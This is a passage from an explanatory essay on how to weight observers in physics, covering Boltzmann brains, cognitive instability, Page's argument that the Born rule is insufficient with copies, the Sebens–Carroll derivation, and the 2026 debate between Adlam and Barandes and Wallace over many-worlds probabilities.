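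Carroll would rather give up the theory. He accepts equal weights for observers with the same data, as in Neal's rule, because this weighting depends only on what observers can know about themselves. You can't check whether a fluctuation produced your memories, so he thinks that giving weight only to ordinary observers assumes the desired answer. It is also hard to separate ordinary observers from those produced by fluctuations. Some fluctuations would be large enough to contain a galaxy whose inhabitants reach broadly correct conclusions about physics, and some ordinary people have wildly inaccurate memories.

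It is also unclear how much you learn from another orderly second. Suppose one ordinary observer and a million fluctuated ones have your data, and only the ordinary observer and one of the million see order for another second. By then, another million observers have fluctuated into existence with memories of that second. If you keep your original weights and condition on the orderly second, your credence that you are ordinary rises from about one in a million to 1/2. If you give equal weight to everyone who now has your data, it remains about one in a million. Carroll uses the second method when he argues that no amount of waiting would help. The test therefore requires a rule for carrying weights from one moment to the next, which UDASSA also lacked in Dai's copying example.

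### An argument that undermines itself

Carroll doubts that observation can exclude the long-lived universe, so he rejects it for another reason. If you are probably a fluctuation, your knowledge of physics is probably a product of chance too, including your reasons for believing in such a universe. Carroll calls such a theory *cognitively unstable*, a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert, because it can't be both true and justifiably believed. He recommends giving it a prior probability at or near zero.

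Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, use a similar observation to dismiss the worry that you are a Boltzmann brain. People learned the laws of motion by trusting their records of the past, so an argument that uses those laws to conclude that the records are false contradicts its own starting point. Rovelli and Wolpert add that the argument relies on incomplete evidence. Jones and Müller point out that cognitive instability remains a threat to cosmological models that predict too many Boltzmann brains, even if this reply reassures you about yourself.

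The charge of instability is a convincing reason not to believe such a model, but it doesn't show that the model is false. A universe could last for e^(10^122) seconds even if nobody in it could have good reason to think so. The charge also applies to the theory and the weighting in combination, so someone who gives fluctuations no weight can believe in a long-lived universe and still trust their records. Carroll's argument therefore depends heavily on his objection to giving fluctuations no weight.

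Müller rejects the choice of weighting altogether. In his view, you are a self state, and McQueen and Müller explain that it is therefore a category mistake to ask whether you are an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann brain.

### Copies and the Born rule

In quantum theory, a state is a sum of possible outcomes, each multiplied by a number called its *amplitude*. Under the *Born rule*, the probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude. Page (2010), in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe*, proves that this rule isn't enough to settle the weighting when an observer has copies.

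Suppose there are identical observers at two distant places, A and B, and each gets the result 1 or 2. The quantum state is a sum of two terms. In one, with amplitude a, the observer at A gets 1 and the observer at B gets 2. In the other, with amplitude b, it is the other way round. The proof goes as follows:

1. By the Born rule, the probability of a 1 is |a|² at A and |b|² at B, and these two numbers add up to 1.
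2. An observer who doesn't know where she is needs a single probability for "I get 1". Page assumes that it is an average of |a|² and |b|² in which both have positive weight. It can therefore never be 1, since at most one of the two numbers is 1.
3. The Born rule gives probabilities for yes-or-no questions, which physicists represent by projection operators. For any such question that can have either answer here, there is some choice of a and b that makes "yes" certain.
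4. In that state the Born rule gives a probability of 1, but by step 2 the probability of "I get 1" is lower. No fixed question can therefore stand for "Do I get 1?"

Page (2008), in *Insufficiency of the Quantum State for Deducing Observational Probabilities*, shows that many additional rules are compatible with the same quantum state. Consider a state that gives probability 1/2 to a small universe and 1/2 to a large one. The small universe has a single location, with an observer who sees red. The large one has four locations, two of them empty and two with observers who see blue. Three of the rules in Page's papers then give different answers:

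| Rule | What it averages over the possible universes | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| Volume weighting | The number of observers who see red | 1/3 |
| Volume averaging | The fraction of locations where someone sees red | 2/3 |
| Observational averaging | The fraction of all observations that are red | 1/2 |

In this example, volume weighting agrees with SIA and observational averaging with SSA.

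Srednicki and Hartle deny that the Born rule fails. They say it gives the correct third-person probabilities, which the xerographic distribution then turns into first-person ones. Both sides agree that the quantum state doesn't determine what we should expect to see, so they differ mainly in what they call the Born rule.

Page thinks data can help choose the additional rule. He suspects volume averaging fits our observations best, because volume weighting seems to lead to Boltzmann brains. If the universe is infinite, one first needs a *measure*, a way of defining what fraction of infinitely many observers see red. Srednicki and Hartle point out that even the right measure wouldn't determine the weighting, although it would make "equal weights" well defined.

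### Uncertainty about one's branch

In Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the Born rule looks like a weighting of observers in different branches. Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argued in 2014 that the rule can be derived from an observer's uncertainty about which branch they are in.

Imagine a particle whose spin can be up or down. A device has measured it, but you haven't looked yet, so there is a copy of you in each branch and neither knows which one it is in. Suppose the two branches have equal amplitudes, and a playing card in another room shows a heart in the up branch and a diamond in the down branch. Reduced to this example, the argument has three steps:

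1. Someone swaps the card, so that the diamond now goes with up and the heart with down. This changes nothing about you or the device, so your credence in up should stay the same.
2. Because the amplitudes are equal, leaving the card alone and reversing the spin and its record would have led to exactly the same final state. That would have changed nothing about you or the card, so your credence in the heart should stay the same too.
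3. The heart went with up before the swap and goes with down after it. Since neither credence has changed, up and down must be equally likely.

The first two steps rest on the *epistemic separability principle*, under which your credences about a local system shouldn't depend on changes only in its environment. The principle also covers unequal amplitudes. Suppose the squared amplitudes are 1/3 for up and 2/3 for down, and a distant event splits the down branch into two equal parts. The three branches now have equal amplitudes, so each gets 1/3 and down gets 2/3 in total. The distant event can't have changed your credence in down, so that credence was 2/3 before the split. If you had counted branches instead, the distant event would have raised it from 1/2 to 2/3.

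This improves on assuming the Born rule, since the principle doesn't mention amplitudes. But the principle concerns what one ought to believe, and one can't derive it from the quantum state. The derivation replaces a specific assumption about the weighting with a more general one.

### Derived or postulated?

Two papers from the summer of 2026 take opposite views on whether the many-worlds interpretation can succeed, with or without such an assumption. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that the interpretation could obtain the Born rule in only three ways, as an axiom, by deduction or by induction, and that all three fail.

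In their view, it can't be an axiom, because the theory's basic laws describe only a wave function for the whole universe. Branches emerge from this wave function much as tables emerge from chemistry, and nobody could derive the existence of tables from a theory of chemistry and then add an axiom that they are all yellow.

Probabilities can't be deduced from premises that contain no probabilities. Adlam and Barandes argue against Sebens and Carroll's use of symmetry by repeating Adlam's objection to the principle of indifference, which is that no process selects which observer you are. They compare many worlds to a round dartboard that nobody throws a dart at.

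Other derivations start from principles of rational choice. A defender can't justify these principles by saying that following them will probably lead to success, because the derivation is supposed to explain "probably". Some branches contain people who always do the opposite of what good sense recommends and still succeed.

On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible future follows your present record in some branch. Adlam and Barandes conclude that your past results therefore give you no reason to expect to be in a branch where the Born rule continues to hold, even though induction from the rule's success so far seems a more promising approach.

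Wallace (2026) argues in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that quantum mechanics as physicists use it already is the many-worlds theory. The alternatives can reproduce the behaviour of slow-moving particles, but no one has satisfactorily extended them to quantum field theory, on which most predictions rely. He holds that objective probabilities are squared amplitudes of branches, or at least depend entirely on them. He also explains that one can't give all branches equal weight, because the same physical state may have 100 branches at one level of description and 10,000 at a finer one, and there is no fact about which number is right.

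Wallace's chapter states the link between squared amplitudes and probability without deriving it. It refers to his 2012 book for the derivation, which uses principles of rational decision of the kind that Adlam and Barandes reject. His argument from the success of quantum mechanics can't supply the link either. Without a weighting, many worlds predicts that every possible series of results occurs, so our particular series is no evidence for it.

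Adlam and Barandes are therefore right that nobody has derived the Born rule from the wave function alone. Their argument against postulating the rule is weaker. They object that a scientific theory shouldn't specify which observer you are, but Srednicki and Hartle show that even a classical theory of a large universe needs an addition of this kind. Adlam and Barandes accept the parallel and expect their argument to apply to the cosmological multiverse too. Anyone who thinks cosmologists can test theories of large universes will see this as a reason to doubt the argument.

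They also claim that no evidence could support such a postulate. Suppose the Born rule gives one result of a measurement a probability of 90%, and you get that result in 90 of 100 repetitions. The chance of getting it exactly 90 times is about 13% with Born weights and about 10^-17 with equal weights for the two outcomes. By Srednicki and Hartle's method, your record therefore favours Born weights by about 10^16 to 1. Adlam and Barandes can answer that somebody has this record whichever weighting you adopt. The disagreement is then about whether having a record yourself gives you more evidence than knowing that somebody has it.

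### Quantum coin flips and simple sequences

Quantum experiments also bear on weights that come from the universal prior. On the many-worlds interpretation, a location program has to specify which sequence of heads and tails an observer sees in 1,000 quantum coin flips. "All heads" has a short description, while a typical sequence takes about 1,000 bits to describe. Because the prior favours short descriptions, one might expect observers to see simple sequences far too often. Quantum coin flips show no such bias, which would violate the Born rule. Physicists have confirmed the rule's probabilities many times, as Adlam and Barandes themselves emphasise.

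The prediction is less extreme than it sounds, because there are so many typical sequences. Suppose the program for "all heads" takes 15 bits, and the program for "the flips are the following 1,000 bits" takes 10 bits plus the sequence itself. Each typical sequence has a weight of only 2^-1010, but there are about 2^1000 of them, so their combined weight is about 2^-10. If these are the only programs, all heads has a probability of 1/33. This is vastly more than the Born rule's 2^-1000, but a single run will probably look random on either view.

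If the bias returned in each new run, about 30 of 1,000 runs would contain only heads. The chance of seeing none would be about one in 23 trillion. The data therefore rule out a weighting that favours simple sequences in each new experiment.

The universal prior over everything you have observed doesn't do this. A program that copies the flips from its own later bits needs the copying instruction only once, however many runs there are. To switch to all heads in run 700, a program must also specify the number 700, which makes it longer. By the convergence theorem, the prior's predictions soon almost match a fair coin's probabilities.

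The same applies to unequal probabilities. A code based on the Born rule gives common results short codewords and rare ones long codewords, so it describes the record with 90 common results in about 47 bits, while a code with one bit per result needs 100. The 53-bit difference corresponds to the factor of about 10^16 found above. If the Born code takes fewer than 53 extra bits to set up, the universal prior will favour it after these observations. But the preference for the Born rule then comes from the data, so the absence of a bias is no evidence that description length is the right way to weight observers.

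### Where the data run out

New observations can thus count against a theory paired with a weighting, or against a translation, as when Cai gets a new sensor. They can't decide between pairs that make the same predictions. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) shows that different assumptions about typicality can lead to the same prediction, and notes that after a failed prediction one may change any part of the framework. For example, a theory of a short-lived universe paired with equal weights predicts that tomorrow will be orderly, and so does a theory of a long-lived universe paired with a weighting that counts only ordinary observers. If two copies of you will always have the same experiences, no observation can bear on how you divide your credence between them.

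Even when two bridging rules make different predictions, the people who test them may get opposite results. Ten rounds in Freya's duplicating machine produce 1,024 notebooks, and 56 of them record blue at least eight times. The owners of those 56 have evidence for a weighting that gives blue 90% over one that gives both colours 50%, while the owners of the other 968 have evidence for equal weights.

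Siding with the majority of notebooks means counting each one equally, which is one of the weightings being tested. The notebooks that support equal weights have about 95% of the total weight under equal weights, and the 56 notebooks that support the 90% weighting have about 93% under that weighting. Each weighting therefore implies that the test will probably confirm it, and the full set of notebooks is the same under both.
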